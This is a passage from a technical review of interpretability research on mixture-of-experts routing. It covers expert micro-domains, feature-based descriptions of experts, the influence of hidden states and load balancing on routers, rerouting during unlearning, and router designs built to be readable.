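In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that each expert handles several fine-grained categories of text that are mostly unrelated to one another. They call this the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, and they call the categories micro-domains, giving anatomy and diseases as examples within medicine. Text contains far more micro-domains than a layer has experts, so several must share an expert. Their main reason for thinking that these are mostly unrelated is that micro-domains that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. They suspect that load balancing also favours unrelated combinations. Many researchers had expected each expert to specialise in a broad subject, such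 as medicine or mathematics, in which case the micro-domains that share an expert would be similar. Lasy and colleagues blame this expectation for the poor results of earlier attempts to interpret routing.

They found the micro-domains with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, corresponds to one readable concept. For GPT-OSS-20B, the set has 131,072 features per layer, and 64 or 128 of them are active on a typical token.

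For each expert, the team took the 20 features that most strongly favoured its selection. They generated a short description of each feature and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. The subject hypothesis, as they state it, predicts one cluster, while 20 features drawn at random would fall into about 16.6.

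Expecting a single cluster is a strict reading of the subject hypothesis, because a subject as broad as medicine could easily fill several of the 50 clusters. But the figure of 16.6 assumes that all clusters are the same size. If some are much larger, random features would fall into fewer clusters, and the experts would look closer to random. The test makes it very unlikely that each expert covers a single narrow topic, but it doesn't establish how coherent the experts are.

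In another check, which did not use clusters, the team ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including GitHub code and scientific papers, through GPT-OSS-20B. A few experts received far more tokens from one source than that source's share of the corpus would suggest. For most pairs of expert and source, the rate was close to that share or below it.

### From features to a description

The team needed to know which features cause the router to select an expert. They started from the routing margin, which is the expert's score minus the score it has to beat:

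$$m_i(x) = s_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. With scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0 and two places, the second expert has a margin of 0.1 and the third has a margin of −0.1. A feature $f$ with strength $z_f$ and direction $d_f$ contributes approximately

$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\, d_f \cdot \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

If a feature contributes 0.3 to the second expert's margin over the third, removing it would lower that margin to about −0.2, and the third expert would replace the second.

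A feature that favours an expert equally on every token can't explain why the router selects that expert for some tokens and not others. The team therefore averaged each feature's positive contributions over the tokens routed to the expert and subtracted the average over all other tokens. They kept the 45 highest-scoring features per expert and assigned no feature to more than one expert.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then wrote the description. For each feature, it was given passages where the feature was active, some in which the router selected the expert and some in which it did not. This contrast is meant to focus the description on the conditions for routing rather than on the feature alone.

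The team picked expert 2 in layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B at random, and its description lists injury words such as "bruised", code and technical notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another expert combines C/C++ preprocessor directives with herbs and spices. A person can state such a list, but "code and technical notation" also covers mathematics, legal citations and punctuation, so it is nearly as broad as the subjects the hypothesis was meant to replace.

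### How well the descriptions predict routing

A second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, tested each description on 100 new passages. In 15 of them, the highlighted tokens were ones the router had sent to the expert. The other 85 contained no such tokens and had random ones highlighted. The model judged whether any highlighted token, in context, fitted the description, and the team scored its answers with F1.

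One of their comparisons uses a method from *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), which reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The paper describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Since a selected expert's output might be close to zero, the method bases each expert's description on the passages where its weighted output is largest.

| Basis for predicting the expert | GPT-OSS-20B | OLMoE |
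|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The 100 tokens most often routed to it | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from passages with its largest weighted outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description from passages with its highest router scores | 0.42 | not reported |
| Description from 45 features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The feature-based descriptions beat both token lists and the method of Herbst and colleagues at every layer tested. On GPT-OSS-20B, the gain over token lists is about 65%, although the conference abstract of *RouterInterp* gives 57%.

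An F1 of 0.49 still means many errors. With one of the two autoencoders, average precision was 0.47 and average recall was 0.64. At those rates, the positive predictions for a typical expert include roughly 10 of the 15 passages routed to it and about 11 of the 85 that were not.

The negative passages may also make the test easier. An expert that processes one token in eight will be used in most passages of more than about two dozen tokens, so a longer passage without it is unusual. Asking the model to separate routed from unrouted tokens within the same passage would be a harder test, and closer to what someone reading a routing record needs.

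Two human raters agreed on whether a description fit in 81% of 150 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49), while human raters and the language model agreed in 86%. This supports using the model as a judge, but the disagreement between the human raters also shows how vague some of the descriptions are.

Herbst and colleagues report F1 above 0.8 for most experts, but half of their test passages were positive, and the passages came from the expert's strongest activations. Always answering "yes" on such a test scores 0.67. The two studies can both be right about the experts they describe. An expert's largest outputs may come from one recognisable task, while the rest of its tokens are a mixture. If so, "closes LaTeX brackets" would describe the expert well when it is most active but would be a poor guide to the ordinary tokens it processes.

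Lasy and colleagues also predicted routing from the features directly, without putting anything into words. In layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B, a linear classifier that used all 128 active features reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for token identity. (This test scores single tokens, so the numbers aren't comparable with those in the table.) Anyone with the model can predict the choice by running its router, but the classifier predicts it from features that people can read. It needs many of them, since F1 fell to 0.19 with only the strongest feature on each token. In layer 16, where the autoencoder reproduces the model's vectors least accurately, the features did worse than an equal number of raw entries from the vector (0.44 against 0.56).

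### Routing as a consequence of hidden states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain specialisation without asking what any expert does. Because the router is linear, the difference between two tokens' scores depends only on the difference between their hidden states:

$$s(x_1) - s(x_2) = W_r (x_1 - x_2)$$

If $W_r$ can stretch a vector by at most a factor of 2 and two hidden states are 0.02 apart, no expert's score can differ by more than 0.04. With the four scores above, the same two experts keep their places. Wang and colleagues refine this by separating the main directions in which hidden states vary, which a projection $\Pi$ picks out, from the rest:

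$$\lVert W_r(x_1 - x_2) \rVert \le \lVert W_r \Pi \rVert\, \lVert \Pi(x_1 - x_2) \rVert + \lVert W_r (I - \Pi)(x_1 - x_2) \rVert$$

The last term is small when the main directions capture most of the variation. On this account, code and prose go to different experts because the model already represents them differently before routing.

The team compared all pairs of tokens from 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar router scores in every model. Some tokens with different hidden states also had similar scores. The same pattern appeared when the team compared whole texts, 100 from the web and 100 on mathematics. Pairs of texts from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states, which would account for the domain differences that earlier studies reported.

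Different hidden states can produce similar router scores. This result from Wang and colleagues contradicts their claim that similarity of hidden states is necessary, as well as sufficient, to explain similar expert use. It is possible because OLMoE's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, but its router returns only 64 scores per layer, so two tokens can differ in at least 1,984 independent directions without changing the scores. Many different hidden states therefore lead to the same experts, much as many sets of attention weights led to the same prediction in the 2019 classifiers.

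"Sufficient" also needs a qualification, because similar scores don't guarantee the same experts when two scores are nearly tied. If the hidden states in the example were 0.1 apart, the third expert could overtake the second without violating the bound. When the team kept only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048 in one test, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may only reorder experts that the router selected anyway. Still, a general resemblance between hidden states predicts the first expert much better than the last one selected.

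The bound is also loose. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the actual differences in scores were far smaller than the bound allows, and the refined version was not much tighter than the simple one. The bound helps explain the choice of experts in terms of hidden states, but it does not precisely predict which experts will run.

Context also changes the choice of experts. At the first layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the word "apple" activated mostly the same experts in an everyday sentence as in a programming one, but the overlap shrank in later layers. *OpenMoE* (2024) had found that most tokens go to much the same experts whatever the context. Wang and colleagues suspect that its models had not trained for long enough. But one word and one short sentence are weak evidence against that finding, and the first-layer result agrees with it.

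In the last layers of GPT-OSS-20B, the choice of experts can lose almost all connection with the text. While reading a prompt, the model used nearly identical experts for a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. When researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen using a single handwritten paragraph, the loss on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%. Removing the same experts did serious damage once the text included the model's answers. The researchers think these layers prepare the start of the answer, and GPT-OSS starts its answers in much the same way whatever the question. If so, the choice of experts there reflects the coming output rather than the token being read.

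The team also recorded which experts three MoE models used on solutions to 30 competition problems written by 60 reasoning models. For each solution, they compared the set of most-used experts that together handled 80% of the routing. Solutions to the same problem by different reasoning models shared about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same reasoning model. This overlap doesn't by itself indicate similar routing, because if an MoE model used all its experts equally, two random sets of that size would share about 67%. But the comparison suggests that which model wrote a solution affects expert use about as much as which problem it solves.

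### What the router reads

If hidden states determine routing, the next step is to ask what put the relevant information there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, split each router score into parts. A router's input is the sum of the token's original embedding $e$, the outputs $a_c$ of the attention layers so far and the outputs $m_c$ of earlier MoE layers, all rescaled by one normalisation step. A score is a dot product with the expert's row $w_n$ of the router matrix, so it splits in the same way:

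$$s_n = w_n \cdot \tilde e + \sum_c w_n \cdot \tilde a_c + \sum_c w_n \cdot \tilde m_c$$

The tildes mark the rescaling. A component that adds 3 to every expert's score does not affect the selection, but one that adds 1, 0 and −1 to three experts' scores does. Li and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence by the variance of its contributions across experts.

They applied this to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. The token's own embedding strongly influenced routing in the first two MoE layers, but its influence fell quickly after that. In most later layers, the outputs of earlier MoE layers mattered more than those of attention layers. This agrees with the "apple" example, since the word itself has the most direct influence in the layers where its routing depends least on context.

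A few experts had an unusually large effect on later routers. One experiment on OLMoE removed the contribution of each layer 1 expert in turn and measured how far the selected experts moved in the rankings of layers 5, 10 and 15. Expert 9 had by far the largest effect. Further tests showed that it also triggers an influential expert in layer 4, and that neither has its full effect without the other. The choice of an expert in layer 10 can therefore depend partly on which expert was chosen in layer 1.

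But a component with high variance across experts may not distinguish between tokens. It could push the same experts up and the same experts down on every token. It would then strongly influence the rankings but would not explain why "bruised" and "the" go to different experts. Explaining that requires measuring how each component's contribution varies from token to token, which variance across experts does not capture.

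### One expert and the whole route

Routing still reflects which token is being processed as the embedding's influence fades, because attention and MoE outputs also carry information about the token. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained networks to reconstruct text using only the lists of experts that GPT-OSS-20B selected. A small network that saw one token's route through all 24 layers identified the exact token 63.1% of the time. A larger one that saw the routes of 32 consecutive tokens together recovered 91.2% of them.

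A single entry in those lists contains far less information. Identifying one of the 201,088 tokens in GPT-OSS's vocabulary takes up to 17.6 bits. Knowing whether a particular expert ran provides at most about 0.54 bits on average, if the router selects that expert for one token in eight. Nuriyev and Kulp put an upper limit of 206 bits on a full route, well above what identifying a token requires. Their decoders recover the text but don't show why the router chose those experts. Still, the result gives some support to Lasy and colleagues' suggestion that combinations of experts, or paths across layers, may be easier to interpret than single experts.

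Even a full route can't contain information about a token that the hidden states lack, because the routers compute the route from those states. The features that Lasy and colleagues use also come from hidden states. Someone who sees expert 2 selected on "bruised" needs the word to know which part of the expert's description applies, and learns nothing new about the word from the expert. The description is more useful for questions about the model, such as which kinds of text it might handle worse if an engineer removed expert 2.

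For such questions, the expert may be too large a unit. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) scores the individual neurons inside experts on text from different domains. On any one token, the gate value multiplies all of an expert's neurons equally, so it can't change their order of importance. The paper calculates how much two domains' important neurons could overlap given the routing, and finds that they overlap less than that, so routing can't account for all of the difference. Two tokens can therefore go to the same expert, with the same gate value, and depend on different neurons within it.

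## Training pressure on gates, and gates designed to be readable

A penalty can push attention off the words a classifier uses, but researchers had to add that penalty deliberately. Routers usually face a penalty in ordinary training. Without one, a router tends to send most tokens to a shrinking set of experts, so most developers add a load-balancing loss that rewards even use. This loss does not depend on which expert suits a token, so it could weaken the connection between gate values and the work they seem to describe.

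### Why a router comes to match its experts

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, follow the router and the experts through training. The router scores expert $i$ by taking the dot product of the token's hidden state $x$ and a vector $r_i$, the expert's row of the router matrix. The expert's own first step is to take dot products between $x$ and the rows $w_{i,k}$ of its input matrices. By the chain rule, a vector that affects the loss only through its dot product with $x$ has a gradient that is a multiple of $x$:

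$$\nabla_{r_i}\mathcal{L} = \gamma_i\, x, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}}\mathcal{L} = \delta_{i,k}\, x$$

Here $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are single numbers, and both are zero if the router doesn't select expert $i$. Plain gradient descent therefore changes $r_i$ and $w_{i,k}$ by adding multiples of the same vectors, the hidden states of the tokens that the router sent to expert $i$. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

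The two sums can still point in different directions because their coefficients differ. If an expert has processed the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), coefficients of 1 and 1 give (1, 1), while coefficients of 1 and −1 give the perpendicular vector (1, −1). The usual optimiser, AdamW, also rescales each coordinate separately, and Ahrac and colleagues accept that coupling doesn't guarantee alignment. Whether routers and experts match has to be tested in trained models.

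The team ran 1,000 Wikipedia article titles through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For each expert selected on the last token, they compared the router score with the strength of the expert's response, measured as the length of the vectors that its two input matrices produced. Higher scores correlated with stronger responses in all three models.

However, selected experts did not always respond more strongly than unselected ones. In OLMoE, their average response was stronger through both matrices in all 16 layers. In Qwen3, it was stronger through one matrix in all 48 layers but through the other in only 13. In DeepSeek, it was stronger through one matrix in 39 of 40 layers and through the other in 22.

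Another test removed the part of each selected expert's input that lies along its router row, while keeping the selection and the gate values fixed. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing the part along a perpendicular direction did (median of 32 directions). Experts therefore seem to use the information that led the router to select them. But the comparison doesn't control for the size of the part removed. The router selects an expert because the input has a large component along that expert's row, so removing this component probably changes the input more than removing a typical control component.

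The match gives router scores some meaning, since a high score usually goes with a strong response in the expert's first step. But the scores don't measure an expert's importance. The expert still has to turn that response into an output, and Engmann and colleagues found that gate values barely predict the damage from removing an expert.

### What load balancing changes

The standard balancing loss multiplies the fraction $f_i$ of routing decisions that go to each expert by the average probability $P_i$ that the router gives it, using a softmax over all $N$ experts:

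$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

If two experts receive 80% and 20% of the tokens and have average probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is 1.24, compared with 1 when both the shares and the probabilities are equal. Because this softmax covers all the experts, each token now changes every row of the router matrix, including the rows of experts that don't process it.

To measure the effect, Ahrac and colleagues trained two models of about a billion parameters from the same starting weights, with 64 experts per layer and six active. One used the balancing loss, and the other added a bias to each expert's score that rose when the expert got too few tokens and fell when it got too many. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the biases. They conclude that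 the loss breaks the coupling and leaves the softmax with less information for distinguishing experts.

However, similar rows mean weaker routing only if the differences between them have also shrunk. Adding the same vector to every row makes the rows more similar, but it changes all the scores for a token by the same amount, so the top-k selection and the softmax output stay the same. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding (1, 1) to both gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a similarity of 0.8, but the difference between the two scores is unchanged for every token.

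The balancing loss may not even be the main cause of the similarity. Its gradient with respect to expert $j$'s score on a token is proportional to

$$p_j \Big( f_j - \sum_i f_i\, p_i \Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the router's probability for expert $i$. These gradients add up to zero across the experts. Under plain gradient descent, the loss therefore pushes some rows one way and the rest the other way, and it can't move their average. AdamW's rescaling makes this only approximately true.

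But the model with the balancing loss also had a router z-loss, which is the square of the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores. With 64 scores near zero, that logarithm is about 4.2, and lowering all the scores together reduces it. Since hidden states don't average to zero, lowering the scores this way pushes every row in a common direction. The z-loss could therefore explain much of the similarity, which a run with only the balancing loss would test.

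OLMoE is better evidence on whether balancing destroys the match between a router and its experts, because its developers trained it with both penalties. It is also the model in which selected experts most consistently responded more strongly than unselected ones. Ordinary balancing may weaken the match, but it evidently doesn't remove it.

Balancing can mislead readers of a routing record in a simpler way. In the earlier example, the router selects two of four experts, whose scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. If the third expert has had too few tokens and gets a bias of 0.2, its adjusted score of 1.1 beats the second expert's 1.0. In the version that Ahrac and colleagues use, the bias affects only the selection, so the third expert gets a gate value of about 0.25, computed from its original score. The gate values don't show that the expert was selected because of the load on the others.

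Ahrac and colleagues also tried a router with no learned weights. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states it has processed, and a token goes to the experts whose averages point in the most similar direction, again with a balancing bias. The score is easy to interpret because it measures how closely the token resembles what the expert usually processes. The table compares the three methods, with one training run for each.

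| Routing method | Perplexity in training | Busiest expert's load above average |
|---|---|---|
| Learned router, balancing loss and z-loss | 15.09 | 53% |
| Learned router, biases | 15.01 | 8% |
| Running averages, biases | 15.40 | 4% |

The readable router's perplexity is 2.6% higher than that of the learned router that uses biases. It does worst on rare words and on tokens that fall between two experts' averages, both of which an average describes poorly.

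### Training that routes around an expert

No published experiment appears to have penalised the gate values of experts that a model needs, as Pruthi's team penalised attention. A model under such a penalty could keep selecting the expert with a small gate value and enlarge the expert's output to compensate. If the penalty drove the gate value to zero, the expert would contribute nothing to the layer's output, and other experts would have to learn its function.

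The closest evidence comes from unlearning, or training a finished model to lose specific knowledge, such as hazardous or copyrighted material. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRIP* that training an MoE model to do this can either erase the knowledge from the experts that hold it or change the router so that questions on the topic go to other experts. They found that the unlearning objective had larger gradients for the router than for the experts, which favours rerouting.

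They measured the change in routing by dividing the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning by the number selected at either time. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this overlap fell to 0.21 with one common method, which means that roughly three of the eight selected experts stayed the same. The figure is for text that the model was supposed to keep handling well, so it shows how far the disruption spread rather than how the model avoided the unwanted topic.

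After unlearning, Zhu and colleagues restored the model's original choice of experts, and accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material rose by 11 percentage points. Unlearning had therefore left some of the knowledge in experts that the router no longer selected. The rise was only 3 points when they had blocked router updates that would change which experts were selected on text to be kept. This constraint also helped the model keep its other abilities. With another unlearning method, accuracy on the questions it was meant to retain was 65% with the constraint and 35% without it, though training took 1.7 times as long.

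The gate values in these models accurately reflected the computation. When the router did not select an expert, the layer ran without it. Under the attention penalty, by contrast, the classifier kept using words that had almost no weight. Even with accurate gate values, it would be a mistake to conclude that a model had lost its knowledge of a topic because it had stopped using an expert on that topic.

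### Choosing the words before classifying

Jain, Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter, the four researchers on the two sides of the 2019 dispute, went on to build a model together. Jain and Wiegreffe later described it as building faithfulness directly into the architecture. The design, set out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), works in stages:

1. Train a model such as BERT on the full texts and use it to score every word, for example by attention or gradients.
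2. Keep the words with the highest scores and delete the rest. A separate extractor can also learn to make this choice.
3. Train a new classifier that sees only the words that remain.

The attention weights are used only to select words, so they no longer have to explain the model that computed them. The new classifier makes its prediction from the selected words alone, and "Ms." can't affect that prediction unless it is selected.

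The classifier receives words rather than hidden states. This matters because hidden states could still carry information from the deleted words. Encoding the remaining words from scratch prevents this.

"Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction" reports that its design predicts better than a 2016 design by Lei and colleagues, which trains the selector and classifier together. Joint training is difficult because the selector either keeps or deletes each word, so small changes to its parameters often have no effect. The new design loses any evidence in the deleted words, which a classifier reading the full text could use.

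The guarantee covers only the last step. It doesn't show why the first model scored those words highly or how the classifier combined them. If the snippet is "not a waste of time", a reader knows which words the classifier received but not whether "not" affected its prediction.

The choice of which words to keep can also carry information, as the borrowed weights could in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment, because the scoring model reads the words it deletes. Choosing one of 179 positions in a review can convey up to about 7.5 bits, while a positive or negative label needs only one. The risk is probably smaller here than in Lei and colleagues' design, because the scoring model is not trained to help the classifier.

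### Keeping experts apart

For experts, the nearest equivalent to selecting words is to give each expert a defined role. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such roles make explanations more faithful. Its models combine several kinds of input, such as a film's poster and its plot summary. Each kind of input has an expert that is meant to handle the information found only in that input. A "redundancy" expert should handle information the inputs share, and a "synergy" expert should handle information that emerges only from combining them. Training enforces these roles by replacing one input with noise. The poster expert's output should change when noise replaces the poster, but stay much the same when noise replaces the plot summary.

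Kim and colleagues suspected that experts with different labels might still learn nearly the same representations, so they tried three versions of a penalty on this overlap. The first penalises the cosine similarity between experts' vectors on each example. The second uses CKA, which compares the experts' representations over a whole batch and ranges from 0 to 1. The third penalises correlations between different dimensions of the experts' vectors.

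Their main measure is comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's score for its predicted class after they mask the features a heatmap ranks highest. They then subtract the drop caused by masking random features, and a larger difference means a more faithful heatmap. The table gives averages over three seeds for user-interface screens (ENRICO), hospital patients (MIMIC-IV) and film genres (MM-IMDb).

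| Dataset and measure | No penalty | Cosine | CKA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENRICO, overlap (CKA) | 0.480 | 0.206 | 0.050 | 0.234 |
| ENRICO, comprehensiveness gap | 13.2 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 22.7 |
| ENRICO, F1 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 52.1 | 51.7 |
| MIMIC-IV, overlap (CKA) | 0.434 | 0.326 | 0.303 | 0.128 |
| MIMIC-IV, comprehensiveness gap | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| MIMIC-IV, accuracy | 86.5 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
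| MM-IMDb, overlap (CKA) | 0.155 | 0.095 | 0.124 | 0.002 |
| MM-IMDb, comprehensiveness gap | 20.4 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| MM-IMDb, F1 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 67.0 | 66.6 |

Every penalty raised the gap on every dataset, and performance fell by at most 1.3 points. Random masking had much the same effect as before, so the penalised models did not simply become more sensitive to missing features. The gap also rose for a standard sparse MoE without roles, from 20.2 to 29.0 on ENRICO.

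The amount of overlap doesn't track the improvement, though. On MM-IMDb, the correlation penalty almost eliminated overlap and the CKA penalty barely reduced it, yet the gaps are practically equal. On MIMIC-IV, the penalty that left the least overlap gave the smallest gain. Kim and colleagues also chose each penalty's strength from 18 candidates by picking the one with the largest gap on validation data, with no equivalent selection for the unpenalised model. Testing on separate data limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. With three seeds, some averages are also imprecise (the 29.1 has a standard deviation of 11.4).

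Role labels did not help by themselves. On ENRICO, a model with neither roles nor the CKA penalty had a gap of 16.5, and adding roles alone lowered it to 13.2. The penalty alone gave 17.5, and the two together gave 29.1.

These scores evaluate heatmaps of input features, not gate values. Kim and colleagues tested the gates on artificial data, where they knew which expert should handle each example. With two kinds of input there are four experts, so equal weighting would give the right one 25% of the weight. Without the CKA penalty, the right expert got an average of 24% across the four kinds of example, and only 16% for synergy. The labels were therefore no useful guide to where the weight went. With the penalty, the average rose to 35% and the synergy figure to 27%, a real improvement, though the wrong experts still got about two thirds of the weight on average.

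### Experts small enough to read

An expert is easier to label when it does less. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, each of the 8,192 experts is a single neuron that reads along one direction of the token's vector and writes along another. Multiplying the written direction by the model's output matrix gives the words that the expert makes more likely. One expert makes "before", "after" and "prior" more likely, and another does the same for the names of European capitals.

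Ternovtsii and Bilak call such experts "monosemantic by construction", meaning that each has a single meaning, but when they inspected the experts, they judged only about 15% to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately mixed. Writing in one direction limits what an expert can do, but that direction can still favour unrelated words.

The interventions are stronger evidence for the clear labels. Rewriting the output direction of a place-name expert cut the probability of geographic words by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts. Steering, which shifts a token's position in the router's space towards a chosen expert, roughly quadrupled the probability of time words for the median prompt of 44.

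Rewriting tests one expert more cleanly than steering does. Steering shifts the token's position, which changes its similarity to every expert in the layer, so other experts may contribute to the effect. Steering towards a time expert alone raised the probability of time words by 567%, but by only 41% when the researchers also steered towards a place expert in the same layer.

A label also doesn't show that the model uses the expert. Blocking an expert labelled with numbers had no measurable effect on number words, and blocking one labelled with words like "moreover" changed the probability of those words by 0.4%. The router rarely selected either expert on the test prompts. The label describes what an expert would write if selected, so a reader also needs the gate value.

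The cosine router's perplexity is 3.6% higher than the linear router's, and it isn't clear that readability requires a cosine router. The word lists come from the experts' output directions, which single-neuron experts have under any router, and steering worked with the linear router too. Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that cosine routing lets people find suitable experts without running test prompts. All of these results come from very small models.

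### A router that prefers quiet experts

Yang and colleagues keep larger experts and try to make the neurons inside them readable. Their model, MoE-X, builds on the observation that networks with many neurons, few of them active at a time, tend to have neurons with clearer meanings. Its experts use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, and its router favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

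The router estimates how many of each expert's neurons are active, because running every expert to count them would lose the computational savings of an MoE. It treats the expert's input weights as draws from a normal distribution, which makes each neuron's input approximately normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that a neuron is active is then $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and the router gives higher scores to experts where this chance is lower. The scores correlated closely with the experts' actual sparsity.

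Yang and colleagues trained models on chess games, where they could check whether neurons corresponded to facts about the board. One score measures how well the best single neuron identifies each fact, and the other measures how well the neurons together reconstruct the board.

| Experts | Router | Single-neuron score | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.424 | 0.734 |
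| Standard | Sparsity-aware | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | Standard | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| ReLU | Sparsity-aware | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU accounted for about 90% of the gain in reconstruction. It cut the number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166, while the new router added little. A dense model with the same number of active parameters scored 0.356 and 0.608, so an ordinary MoE was already easier to interpret than a dense model by these measures.

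The effect on performance is inconsistent. On web text, the small MoE-X had a worse perplexity than a standard MoE of the same size (19.42 against 18.36), but the medium version had a better one (14.78 against 15.43). Both MoE-X models did better than the corresponding GPT-2 models, which had fewer active parameters.

MoE-X makes neurons more readable, but its gate values are a poor guide to how much each expert contributes to the output. A high gate value means that the router predicts few of the expert's neurons will be active. An expert with no active neurons would therefore get the highest possible score, even though it outputs zero. The scores also lie between −1 and 1, so the larger of two gate values can never exceed about 0.88, however different the two experts are.

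Designers can instead define the gate as a measure of importance. *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (2026) gives each expert more weight when the input features have larger attribution scores for that expert. This makes the gate readable by definition, but the paper's experiments showed that attribution scores are not automatically a reliable basis for routing. The results depended strongly on the method used to reduce each expert's many attributions to a single number.

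### Information from outside the label

In all of these expert designs, earlier layers have already mixed other parts of the input into the hidden state that an expert receives. Extracting bare words avoids this mixing. When Ternovtsii and Bilak put the word "bank" into "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", the two occurrences shared only one of their four experts at the first round of selection. That is useful behaviour, but it means an entry such as "bank, expert 760" reflects the neighbouring words as well as "bank".

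Unlearning experiments show how strongly earlier layers affect a router's choices. When Zhu and colleagues froze all the router weights and trained only the rest of the model, routing still changed. The old and new selections had an overlap of 0.57, compared with 0.43 when the routers were trained too. The updated experts in early layers had altered the hidden states that later routers take as input. *SEUF* (2024) had already reported that selections shift even with frozen routers, for the same reason. Freezing a readable router therefore doesn't ensure that its choices keep the same meaning.

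In Kim and colleagues' models, the poster expert also receives the plot summary. Training discourages it from using the summary but doesn't prevent it. A designer could guarantee that the label is accurate by giving this expert only the poster, much as the extraction model gives its classifier only the selected words.

Even then, the summary could still affect the score through the gate. Suppose the poster expert gives "comedy" a score of 2, another expert gives it 0, and the router puts a weight of 0.9 on the poster expert for one summary and 0.2 for another. The combined score is 1.8 with the first summary and 0.4 with the second, although the poster and the poster expert's output are the same. A heatmap of the poster expert would not show the words that caused the difference. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep the summary from the router as well, and the router could then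 no longer use it to decide how much to rely on the poster.

Such restrictions are harder to apply in language models. Their experts process tokens after attention has combined them with earlier ones, and a layer that received only the word "bank" could not tell a river bank from a central bank.
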